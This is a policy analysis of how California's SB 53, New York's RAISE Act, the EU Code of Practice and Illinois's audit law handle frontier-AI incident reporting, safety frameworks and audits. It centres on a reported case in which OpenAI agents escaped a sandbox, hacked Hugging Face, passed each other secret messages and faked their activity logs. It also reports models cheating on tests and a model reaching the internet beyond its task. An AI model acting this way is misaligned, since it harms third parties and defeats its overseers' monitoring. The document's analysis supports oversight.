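**Theft of weights.** The agents were looking for test answers, not model weights. Even if they had copied a frontier model's weights, the incident would not fall in this category, because nobody died or suffered bodily injury.

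**Harm from a catastrophic risk.** The agents' behaviour closely matches part of the definition of catastrophic risk, because they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But the breach fell far short of the casualties or property damage that the definition requires. Arnold and Llerena don't read the clause as covering a catastrophic risk that materialises only in part and causes a smaller harm. A lawyer could argue that it does, but their reading is more natural, because it is hard to say that a risk of mass death has materialised when nobody has died.

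**Loss of control.** OpenAI lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense of the phrase. The Act does not define "loss of control", but the incident would not qualify under any definition because this clause also requires death or bodily injury.

**Deception.** This clause does not require injury, but it sets several conditions, and the breach must meet all of them.

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES told a state hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The office later said that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it does not explain why the deception clause did not apply to this breach.

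In July, Arnold and Llerena were unsure whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. The agents might simply have used every available means to complete their task, and there was no public evidence that they had tried to hide what they did. Such evidence appeared in late August, when two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published an investigation. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs.

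A developer uses activity logs to see what its agents have done, so a faked log is strong evidence of deception. It may not be enough to meet the clause, which covers deception used "to subvert" controls or monitoring. OpenAI could argue that its agents faked the logs for another reason, such as getting a better score on the test. An agent's purpose is hard to prove, and the Act does not specify how to prove it.

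The law's exclusion for evaluations covers only those designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception that subverts the developer's controls. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking inside a closed environment, and Arnold and Llerena conclude that the exclusion arguably does not apply. The public broadcaster KQED reported in *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the wording better.

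They consider the last condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to meet. The breach caused limited financial harm and no injuries, far short of a catastrophe. Better hacking skills raise the potential for harm, but so do most improvements in a model's capabilities.

There is a reasonable case on the other side, because the Act names autonomous cyberattacks and evasion of control as two ways a model could cause a catastrophe, and OpenAI's agents did both to a real company. Whether this shows a material *increase* in risk depends on the baseline, which the Act does not set.

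The deception clause might therefore have applied, at least on the facts known by the end of August. Snow gave his answer before METR published its findings. If the faked logs made the breach reportable, OpenAI could also argue that its 15 days to report began only when it discovered the faking.

Arnold and Llerena have a more basic objection to the clause. Officials need a report to find out whether a model deceived its developer and whether the danger has grown, but under SB 53 the developer has to answer both questions to know whether it must report.

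### Would New York or the EU have required a report?

New York's law was not yet in force in July 2026, but it uses the same definition, which would have raised the same doubts. The "reasonable belief" standard would have helped where the facts were uncertain, because a developer with good reason to suspect its agents of faking logs could not have waited for proof before reporting. But it would not have settled what "materially increased catastrophic risk" means.

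The EU's rules come closest to covering the breach. The Code, which OpenAI has signed, sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, expressly including cyberattacks. OpenAI publicly linked its models to the attack on 21 July, so an initial report would have been due by 26 July at the latest. Counted from the same day, the American deadlines would have been 24 July in New York and 5 August in California.

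Even so, OpenAI could have disputed that it had a duty to report. Under the Code, the AI Act's definitions prevail over the Code's own, and the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cyberattacks. To qualify, the breach would have to involve one of the harms the Act lists, such as serious damage to property or a violation of data protection rights. KQED reported in July that it was still unclear whether the agents had taken data belonging to Hugging Face's customers or partners.

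One of the models was also unreleased. The Code counts a company's own use of a model as "use", and signatories accept that they should manage risk during development too. But they are mainly supposed to detect incidents through monitoring that starts only when a model goes on the market. The Commission has questioned OpenAI about recent safety incidents but has not published its view of whether this one was reportable.

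### How the public found out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. In its notice, it described more than 17,000 automated actions within hours and attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities.

The public therefore learned about the breach because the victim noticed it and chose to announce it. If the agents had attacked a company with weaker security, or one that preferred to keep quiet, OpenAI might still have disclosed the attack, but SB 53 would not clearly have required it to. KQED points out that California requires companies to disclose breaches of people's data but has no similar public disclosure rule for an AI developer whose model escapes.

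More incidents became public after OpenAI's disclosure. KQED noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, and warned that other companies might have had failures without disclosing them. Meta disclosed one soon afterward. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover these incidents either.

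The METR and Redwood investigation provided far more detail than either company's first announcement. About 1,200 agents had found a shared message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. But OpenAI let the investigators examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, the investigators also agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem.

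Outsiders therefore learned a good deal about what the agents did, but much less about what OpenAI's managers knew and when, which a regulator would probably examine first. California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation, and the state later sued over the breach.

A report under SB 53 would not have filled these gaps. Cal OES would have received the four facts in confidence, which is much less than OpenAI voluntarily made public. Arnold and Llerena list questions such a report could leave open, including how secure the sandbox was, how long OpenAI took to detect the breach, whether it had seen similar behaviour before and when it planned to resume testing.

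### Proposals to change the law

On 3 August, Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI defines a serious incident as conduct that "could bypass" another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

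This definition would be an improvement. It would almost certainly cover the Hugging Face breach, and it does not require injury, proof of deception or a judgment about catastrophic risk. The word "could" might extend it to failed attempts. But it would leave out the theft of a model's weights, an agent that escaped its sandbox but stayed inside its developer's network, and an agent that destroyed another company's data without reading it.

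Monitoring also doesn't ensure disclosure. A company could watch its models closely, see one break into a hospital's database and tell no one. To make companies tell anyone outside, the amendment would have to add such incidents to the list of those that developers must report.

OpenAI's proposal could also hurt its competitors. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, warning that the extra staff and technology could create a "moat" around established developers. OpenAI said that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays". The risk to competitors is a reasonable objection to requiring continuous monitoring, but a weak one to requiring reports, which cost far less. Few start-ups can afford to train a model above SB 53's computing threshold, and lawmakers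 could limit monitoring duties to developers above the revenue threshold.

Arnold and Llerena would go further and have developers report stolen weights and loss of control even if nobody gets hurt. They would also cover events that are unexpected, reveal advanced capabilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or expose a failure of safety or security. They would give an agency limited power to revise the definition to keep it up to date. They also want officials to have investigative powers, because nobody can predict every question a serious incident will raise.

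California's agencies can do little of this alone. A spokesperson for Governor Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the Department of Technology's annual review covers only which models and developers the law binds, not the definition of a critical safety incident, and Cal OES has no power to change that definition either. The legislature would have to change it, and its session was in its last days when OpenAI made its request.

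New York can move faster because the DFS office has rule-making power. It probably can't rewrite the Act's definition of a critical safety incident, but it could require separate reports on escapes from test environments. Such a rule would apply to most of the companies that SB 53 covers.

Senator Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach. In early September, he and two other lawmakers behind the existing laws, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, asked developers to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework with independent verification. Didech wrote Illinois's SB 315, which uses the same definition of a critical safety incident as the other two states. According to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), the three said the pact would not replace government action.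 Such a pact might slow development, but it would not by itself require anyone to report an incident.

### Should developers report near misses?

The Code of Practice defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. The Hugging Face breach was a near miss by California's standards, because it involved two of the listed routes to a catastrophe but did not cause catastrophic harm.

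Catastrophes should be extremely rare, so a law that requires reports only of catastrophes will give officials very little to learn from. Near misses are more common and often have the same causes, which is why NASA collects reports of them from pilots. If OpenAI had been required to report the irregular activity it noticed in May, for example, officials would have had some warning weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. They might not have understood its importance, and Cal OES could not have ordered OpenAI to stop testing, but they could at least have asked questions.

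It is hard to define which incidents developers must report. According to Arnold and Llerena, METR had reported a few months before the breach that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. One model was told to update a web app but instead took a screenshot of a fake version. If developers had to report every such trick, Cal OES could receive thousands of reports and miss the few serious ones.

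A near-miss rule that covered failed attacks by outsiders would produce even more uninformative reports, because criminals constantly probe large companies' networks. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies of safety-critical industries, excludes cases in which outsiders compromise an AI system and studies only the harms that AI causes. A near-miss rule could similarly cover dangerous behaviour by a model but require reports about outside attackers only if they succeed in copying or altering the weights.

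A rule that required companies to report every alarming result would also give them a reason to run easier tests. SB 53's exclusion for evaluations designed to elicit deception helps prevent this, and a near-miss rule would need a similar one. It will not always be clear which behavior a test was designed to elicit. KQED describes a test of Anthropic's Mythos model in which a researcher asked an early version to escape from a closed environment and send a message. The model did so, then found a way to reach the wider internet. The researcher had not asked for this, so only the later steps should count as a near miss.

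The EU has taken a middle course. The European Commission's draft guidance on high-risk AI systems notes that the AI Act contains no duty to report mere "incidents", and the Code does not require a separate report for each near miss. But the AI Office can still learn of near misses. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a near miss can require a company to reassess its safety framework, and to update its Model Report if the near miss materially undermines the company's reasons for considering the risk acceptable. This applies even if the near miss involved another company's similar model, so the Hugging Face breach could have required OpenAI's competitors to revise their reports.

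This approach filters out trivial events, but each company decides whether a near miss is serious enough to undermine its earlier conclusions. A company that has just told the AI Office its model is safe may be slow to decide it was wrong.

A list of specific events would leave less to the company's judgment. American aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of certain events, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls, even if nobody gets hurt. For AI, a list could begin with three events:

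- a model reaches a network, account or computer that its developer had barred it from, outside a test designed to see whether it would;
- a model disables or falsifies the records that its developer uses to monitor it;
- someone copies a frontier model's weights without permission.

The Hugging Face breach would have met the first condition immediately, and the second when investigators found the faked logs. Neither condition requires anyone to decide what an agent intended or whether catastrophic risk has increased.

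The reporting burden would be manageable if more dangerous incidents had shorter deadlines. If its model had affected another organisation, a developer could send a short notice within 72 hours and a fuller account after containing the problem. It could report incidents that stayed inside the company every three months, along with its internal-use summary. Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reporting for many incidents, partly because it lets engineers deal with the emergency first. Developers could also group similar incidents, as the Code already allows for serious ones.

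Companies will report more freely if a report can't easily be used against them. A recital to the Code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the law firm act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice. The reporting sections of SB 53 and the RAISE Act lack even that assurance. Lawmakers who extend these laws to near misses should consider barring penalties based solely on a prompt and honest report, while leaving companies liable for the harm they cause.

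Officials also need enough technical knowledge to interpret the reports. If an agent reached a forbidden server, for example, they need to be able to tell a harmless configuration error from the start of an attack. New York may find it easier than California to pay for that expertise because its DFS office can charge developers for its running costs.

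## Can outsiders understand and compare what is published?

A patient reader can understand most of the safety frameworks that the largest AI developers have published under SB 53, but comparing them is much harder. Although the companies describe similar risks in similar language, they define their thresholds differently and seldom give the numbers that trigger action.

### Which document counts?

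Readers first have to find the right document. Anthropic announced its compliance plans on 19 December 2025, the first major company to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It wrote a new Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements. Anthropic said its better-known 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy "will remain our voluntary safety policy".

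OpenAI also has two documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its SB 53 framework and the public summary of its framework under the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI released it on 28 May 2026, almost five months after SB 53 took effect (OpenAI, 2026). The company's older Preparedness Framework was already public and presumably served as its SB 53 framework until then. OpenAI still uses the older document to define its own approach to the most serious risks.

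| Company | Framework for SB 53 | Separate voluntary policy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | Preparedness Framework |
| Google | Apparently its Frontier Safety Framework | None apparent |
| Meta | Apparently its own safety framework, which predates the law | None apparent |
| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | None apparent |

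Outsiders have to partly guess Google's position, because Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, does not name any statute. The closest it comes is a footnote linking to Anthropic's post about SB 53.

Whether a company publishes one document or two matters legally, because SB 53 probably does not bind it to promises that appear only in a voluntary policy. The Attorney General could argue that the voluntary policy also meets the Act's definition of a framework, but a company that had designated another document as its framework would contest this.

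OpenAI's reason for keeping two documents is that its voluntary policy can go beyond the law and use different definitions. This is reasonable, since companies may promise more when a promise can't lead to a penalty. But readers then have to study both documents and work out which promises bind the company. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a staff member at GovAI, an AI governance research centre, tentatively welcomed the fact that Google has no separate compliance document. GovAI researchers had earlier argued that Anthropic and OpenAI did not need two documents.

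### When is a model too helpful to a bioweapon maker?

OpenAI and Google both have a written threshold for help with biological weapons. OpenAI sorts models into three tiers:

- **Tier 1.** The model offers little more than public sources do, or gives minor help to experts.
- **Tier 2.** It gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021.
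- **Tier 3.** It enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention.

Google has two levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons combined. Both depend on how much a model helps "low to medium resourced actors" compared with a world without generative AI. A model reaches the lower, "tracked" level if its help creates a material risk of attacks that cause "significant but not severe harm", and the higher, "critical" level if the additional expected harm is severe.

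If a new model could guide a biology graduate through making a known pathogen, OpenAI would place it in Tier 2. Google's classification would depend on whether the expected harm is "significant" or "severe", but Google does not explain the difference or attach a number of deaths to either word. The GovAI reviewer made the same complaint. So a reader who knows how OpenAI classified the model can't tell how Google would classify it, although the two companies are worried about nearly the same thing.

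Neither company states in its framework what test result would establish that a model has reached a given capability level. OpenAI runs tests before deployment and decides in advance what performance would suggest that a model has reached a new tier, but it doesn't name the tests or give those performance levels in the framework. The final decision is "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The table of tiers contains no numerical measures, although OpenAI describes the tiers as a system that "quantifies" a model's capabilities.

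OpenAI's examples may also confuse a lay reader. One example of a capability in Tier 1, the lowest tier, is "step-by-step procedural guidance with specific parameters", which sounds like what an attacker would want. An expert may know why it belongs in that tier, but OpenAI does not explain why.

A reader also cannot predict what a company will do once a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI will not deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, which it does not define. For a model at the critical level, Google requires a safety case, a reasoned argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable, and recommends a level of protection for the model's weights. But when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, Google can consider that a rival has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. Google could therefore treat two equally capable models differently,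 depending on what competitors had done.

### xAI's vanishing numbers

xAI once offered something more concrete. In the framework it wrote for SB 53, xAI (2025) set a limit on how often a deployed model may answer restricted questions about biology and chemistry: less than 1 time in 20. It also named the public tests it used to measure knowledge that could help someone make a weapon.

This number is a limited measure of danger because it shows how often the model refuses, and a model with a good refusal rate can still be dangerous if someone finds a way around the refusals. The question set is also internal, so outsiders can't judge how hard it is. But anyone who learns the answer rate can tell whether xAI met its own standard.

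xAI's other number concerned honesty. It would deploy a model only if the model was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares what a model answers when asked neutrally with what it answers under pressure to lie. A model that lied in 49 out of 100 such tests would pass. No expertise is needed to find that standard lax, which is a good reason for companies to publish numbers and also a reason they might prefer not to.

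xAI's (2026) framework, which took effect on 30 June, contains neither numerical limit and no longer names any specific test. It has no changelog and doesn't explain the removal. Dropping both limits looks like a material change, for which SB 53 requires a published justification. xAI may have published one elsewhere, but someone who reads only the framework will not learn that the limits existed.

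The June version also states that xAI reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", but it does not set out any. OpenAI's framework, published a month earlier, contains the same sentence along with several pages of tables describing the tiers. Other passages closely match Google's. xAI seems to have borrowed the wording without the detail behind it, so similar language across the industry is poor evidence that companies follow similar practices.

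| Can a reader find this for biological risks? | OpenAI | Google | xAI, December 2025 | xAI, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names of the tests | No | No | Yes | No |
| A score that triggers action | No | No | Yes, for refusals | No |
| Whose abilities the threshold concerns | Novices and experts | People with low to medium resources | No | No |
| The baseline for comparison | Tools available in 2021 | No generative AI | No | No |

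Thresholds for loss of control are even vaguer. Google's threshold applies when a model has enough stealth and awareness of its situation that "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". The GovAI reviewer called this definition "notably vague" and arguably the most important one to get right. OpenAI puts a model in Tier 2 if it matches a human expert on long tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by people or software monitoring its written reasoning. OpenAI says most of its loss-of-control tiers are exploratory.

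After the Hugging Face breach, an outsider could not tell which tier OpenAI's agents belonged to, because the framework has no test for deciding. METR found that the agents had faked their own logs, which resembles one of OpenAI's examples for Tier 2, a model that exploits gaps in monitoring. But a few faked logs are not enough to establish that a model can evade detection *reliably*.

### What the scorecards show

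Several groups have tried to compare companies for the public. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven AI researchers and governance experts reviewed evidence gathered up to 3 June from public documents and a survey of the companies. Each reviewer gave a grade for each area, and the institute averaged the grades. The four indicators for safety frameworks cover how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, and how they govern that process.

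| Company | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | B- |
| Meta | C- | D+ |
| xAI | D | D |

The index found that all five companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but some of the frameworks lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clarity about who makes decisions. xAI received a low grade even before it removed its numerical thresholds. Reviewers objected that it had no procedure linking a breached threshold to a decision about deployment. Mistral, a French company that has signed the EU's Code of Practice, received an F, and the institute urged it to publish a full framework. The Code's commitment to publication is weak and probably allows Mistral not to publish one, if the commitment applies to Mistral's models at all.

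The grades usefully summarize expert opinion, but they do not measure legal compliance. Reviewers could weight the indicators as they liked, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much they disagreed. Besides disclosure, the information-sharing grade covers whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a public statement on superintelligence in October 2025, so a company could publish excellent safety reports and still lose marks for declining to sign.

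The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, is closer to a checklist. Its 2025 edition scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024, but the two averages are not directly comparable because the researchers had changed many of the indicators and added new companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. The 2025 edition came out before SB 53 took effect, which makes it a baseline for judging the law. Many of its indicators concern topics such as training data and labour, so a high score does not mean that a company has disclosed much about catastrophic risk.

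Other researchers compare the documents without ranking companies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* examines what twelve developers' policies have in common. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compares company frameworks with international risk management standards. This comparison is more demanding because the industry did not write those standards about itself. Both projects depend on companies publishing enough text to compare.

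### What a public rewrite lets readers see

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic completely rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy as version 3.0. Because the company treats the policy as voluntary, SB 53's duty to justify material changes probably did not apply. Anthropic explained the changes anyway, so the rewrite is a good test of how much readers can learn from a well-documented change.

Outsiders can learn a lot from what is published. Anthropic (2026) keeps a page that lists every version of its safety policy since 2023, with dated summaries and, for most recent versions, a "redline" that marks each change. In an October 2024 entry, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and that it was extending the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. Readers can judge whether the reason for the extension was good or just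 convenient, because the entry gives the deadline, the breach and the explanation.

The page is least helpful on the biggest change, version 3.0. It has no redline for that version, presumably because so little of the old text survived. The short summary describes new Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out detailed safety goals, and Risk Reports, which quantify risk across all the company's deployed models. It does not mention that Anthropic had weakened its pledge to pause development, which the Future of Life Institute calls a "walk-back" and wants the company to reverse. Readers would have to look elsewhere to learn of this. The contents page of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists an appendix on "Commitments Related to Competitors", and a separate post gives the company's reasoning.

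By comparing dates in the archive, readers can also question the timing of the rewrite, which they could not do from a single document. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had concluded that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required judgments "more subjective than we would like". The company may have been abandoning a method that no longer worked, loosening a rule just before the rule would have constrained it, or both. Outsiders cannot tell from the published record how much each reason mattered.

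Readers got Anthropic to change the wording of its policy. Version 3.0 had a threshold for AI that could compress two years of progress into one. Some readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the pace of AI progress or only doubling researchers' productivity, which might speed up progress much less if computing power were scarce. In April, version 3.1 specified that it meant the pace of progress. It also stated more clearly that Anthropic could pause whenever it thought that appropriate. Anthropic said neither edit significantly changed the policy's substance.

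Anthropic had published two more versions by 26 May, including one that revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Anyone comparing Anthropic with another company therefore has to specify the month.

### Who has used the documents?

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that compliance would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Events in the first year have partly supported this prediction. In February a watchdog, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model, and OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied.

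Journalists were reading safety policies closely before the law required such policies. In Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a reporter asked Anthropic what a commitment means if the company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. Anthropic replied that it had a defined process for changes that required its board's approval.

Legislators have used company policies mainly as a model for laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice, while more ambitious bills failed. Published frameworks gave lawmakers something workable to copy, but also let the companies influence the standard that would later apply to them.

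Investors may be pushing the other way. The commentary *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that staying at the frontier takes so much money that even a company founded on safety comes under pressure to put returns first. An investor who reads a framework closely might worry more about a promise to halt a profitable release than about a missing safeguard.

Companies that changed their conduct because an outsider read their framework are much harder to find. Anthropic's clarifications in April are the clearest response to readers, but they changed only wording. OpenAI tightened its safeguards after its agents broke into another company, and that accident explains the change better than anything in a published document. The strongest effect so far is on the documents themselves, which became fuller as the legal deadlines approached. Toxic-release reporting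 changed conduct faster, but it gave readers a figure in pounds of chemicals, and AI frameworks have no comparable figure.

### Should there be a standard form?

A standard form would make comparison far easier. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template that any developer may copy, with a key showing which passages come from the EU's rules and which from SB 53. In the August 2025 version, a model reaches the threshold for cyberattacks when it succeeds half the time on hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. If two companies adopted that threshold and ran the same challenges, readers could compare their results directly. METR cautions that the template may not satisfy either set of rules and is not its recommendation of what a framework should contain.

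The argument against standard forms is that the science is too young. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that frameworks have to prepare for capabilities and risks that have not yet emerged. A form designed around chatbots might have had no place to report agents that fake their logs. When Anthropic published its compliance framework, it asked Congress for a national law with flexible, lightweight requirements that could adapt as best practices emerged. Companies might also train their models to do well on a mandatory test and neglect dangers it missed.

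These are good reasons not to write particular tests into a statute, but they do not show that every company should choose its own headings. A regulator could standardise the questions and leave companies free to choose their methods. For each type of catastrophic risk, a form could ask for:

- the name of each test and who ran it;
- the result, with its margin of error;
- the level, set in advance, that would trigger action;
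- the safeguards in place and how often expert testers defeated them;
- what had changed since the last report, and why.

A form like this would show readers which companies had tested for a risk, which had set a limit and which had moved it, though readers still could not directly compare results from different tests. Companies could redact a result that would help an attacker. The form would also have made it obvious when xAI removed its two limits, because the boxes would have been empty.

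New York's DFS office could probably introduce such a form by regulation and revise it every year or two as testing improved, while California would need a new law. Some companies may support the idea. In its June 2026 proposal, *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) called for developers to test for a defined set of catastrophic risks, publish what they find and answer to a government agency with authority to act on the results. These requirements are considerably firmer than the flexible standards it had asked for six months earlier.

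### Could a company publish the probability of a catastrophe?

None of the three laws requires a developer to publish its estimate of how likely a catastrophe is, though people exposed to the risk might reasonably want that number more than anything else in the developer's framework. OpenAI writes in its framework that it estimates the probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and xAI writes that it does so for each systemic risk, but neither framework contains a figure.

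A company could estimate the annual probability of a catastrophe by breaking a scenario into steps. For an engineered pandemic, it might estimate the chance in a given year that someone tries to use its model to make a pathogen, that the person gets past the safeguards, that the model's help lets them make a pathogen they otherwise couldn't, and that the attack then succeeds. Multiplying the four estimates gives the annual probability, provided that each one assumes the earlier steps have happened.

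Multiplying the estimates also multiplies their errors. Suppose the answer is 1 in 10,000, but each of the four estimates could be three times too high or too low. If all the errors ran in the same direction, the result would be wrong by a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 81. The true probability could be as high as about 1 in 120 or as low as 1 in 810,000, and those two figures would justify very different policies.

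Engineers make such calculations for nuclear reactors using decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail, but they have still been overconfident. In January 1979, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island, America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary of its first major risk study, after reviewers found that the study had understated its uncertainty. AI developers have no comparable failure records, and their scenarios involve attackers who can adapt.

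A company would also have a strong incentive to choose reassuring assumptions, and no one could prove it wrong until a catastrophe happened. Publishing a single official-looking risk estimate could therefore leave the public worse informed. But if a company's staff privately thought that the annual risk of catastrophe was 1 in 100, the public would have a strong claim to know.

A company's risk estimate would be most useful as a range, published with the assumptions behind each step and alongside estimates from people the company does not pay. Outsiders could then debate the steps and test some of them. For example, they can measure how often a skilled tester gets past a model's safeguards, even though they can't observe the probability of a pandemic.

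## Who checks that the disclosures are accurate?

California and New York require AI developers to publish information about catastrophic risk, but neither requires an independent audit, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require one, starting in 2028. California has since begun to regulate AI auditors but does not require developers to hire them. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

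### Involvement is not verification

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require large frontier developers to summarise how far third-party evaluators were involved in their risk assessments. A company might report that an outside laboratory tested whether its new model could help with biological weapons, and that the model stayed below the company's threshold. Both statements could be true even if the laboratory had the model for only three days, tested an earlier version or disagreed with the company's conclusion. Neither law requires the company to publish the laboratory's findings or to let the laboratory check the summary.

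To verify the report, someone independent would have to compare it with the company's records. That person would need to know which tests the company ran, on which version of the model, and whether it left out any bad results. This is a different job from testing the model, though the same organisation could do both.

### When the Code of Practice requires outside testing

The EU's Code of Practice requires more outside testing than the American laws do. Signatories commit to testing each model with systemic risk themselves and to having qualified independent evaluators test it too. The company chooses the evaluators and presumably pays them. The Code calls for testing teams to have adequate access to the model, enough information and enough time.

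A company may do without external evaluators if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. It may also do without them if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still couldn't appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it could also help a company whose terms few good evaluators would accept, such as little access to the model and a strict confidentiality agreement. The company must at least justify the lack of external evaluation in its Model Report, and the AI Office has its own powers to investigate.

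Any available reports from external evaluators also go into the Model Report, which the public may never see. These evaluators test the model, while the company itself assesses whether it has followed its safety framework.

### Illinois requires an annual audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, copies most of its disclosure duties from California. Its main addition is an annual audit of every large frontier developer, from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The main rules are:

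- The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other.
- The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying.
- The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The report must also describe the auditor's methods and any conflicts of interest.
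- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

The audit under Illinois's AI safety law covers the section on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries, but not the separate section on incident reports. An auditor therefore wouldn't have to check whether the developer had reported every critical safety incident. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit more broadly, as one of compliance with the Act's obligations.

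Within its scope, the audit could be thorough. The same section bans materially misleading statements and allows only necessary redactions, so the auditor should check compliance with both rules. In California, by contrast, no one routinely compares a redacted document with the original. Californians would also benefit from the Illinois audits, because developers must publish the reports on their websites.

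State officials may see less than the auditor does. The developer sends them the redacted report, and the Illinois Act also allows redactions if they ask for access. An auditor could describe a serious violation in a passage that the developer then blacks out as a trade secret. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have given the Attorney General the unredacted report on request, according to a summary on LegiPlex. Illinois should do the same, particularly since its Act already exempts unredacted reports from public records requests.

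Capitol News Illinois reports that lawmakers responded to concerns from Anthropic and others with amendments on auditors' qualifications, the content of audits and the protection of proprietary information. Lawmakers also delayed the effective date by a year, to 2028. A developer may follow a federal scheme instead of the Act only if that scheme also requires independent audits. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the California and New York laws lack this condition.

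### California regulates the auditors

On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors. According to a guide published by Mondaq, neither requires a developer to get an audit.

AB 1405 creates a public registry of auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may offer or conduct a "covered" audit in California, meaning one that assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. A test of whether a model can help make a weapon might not count as a covered audit unless a legal duty depended on it. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject matter at the audited company in the previous 12 months.

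SB 813 adds a voluntary credential for auditors that can show expertise in AI risk, known under the law as independent verification organizations. If someone sues a company over harm from its model, whether the company had an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This gives companies a reason to pay for an audit, but a cautious lawyer might advise against one because a critical report could help the person suing.

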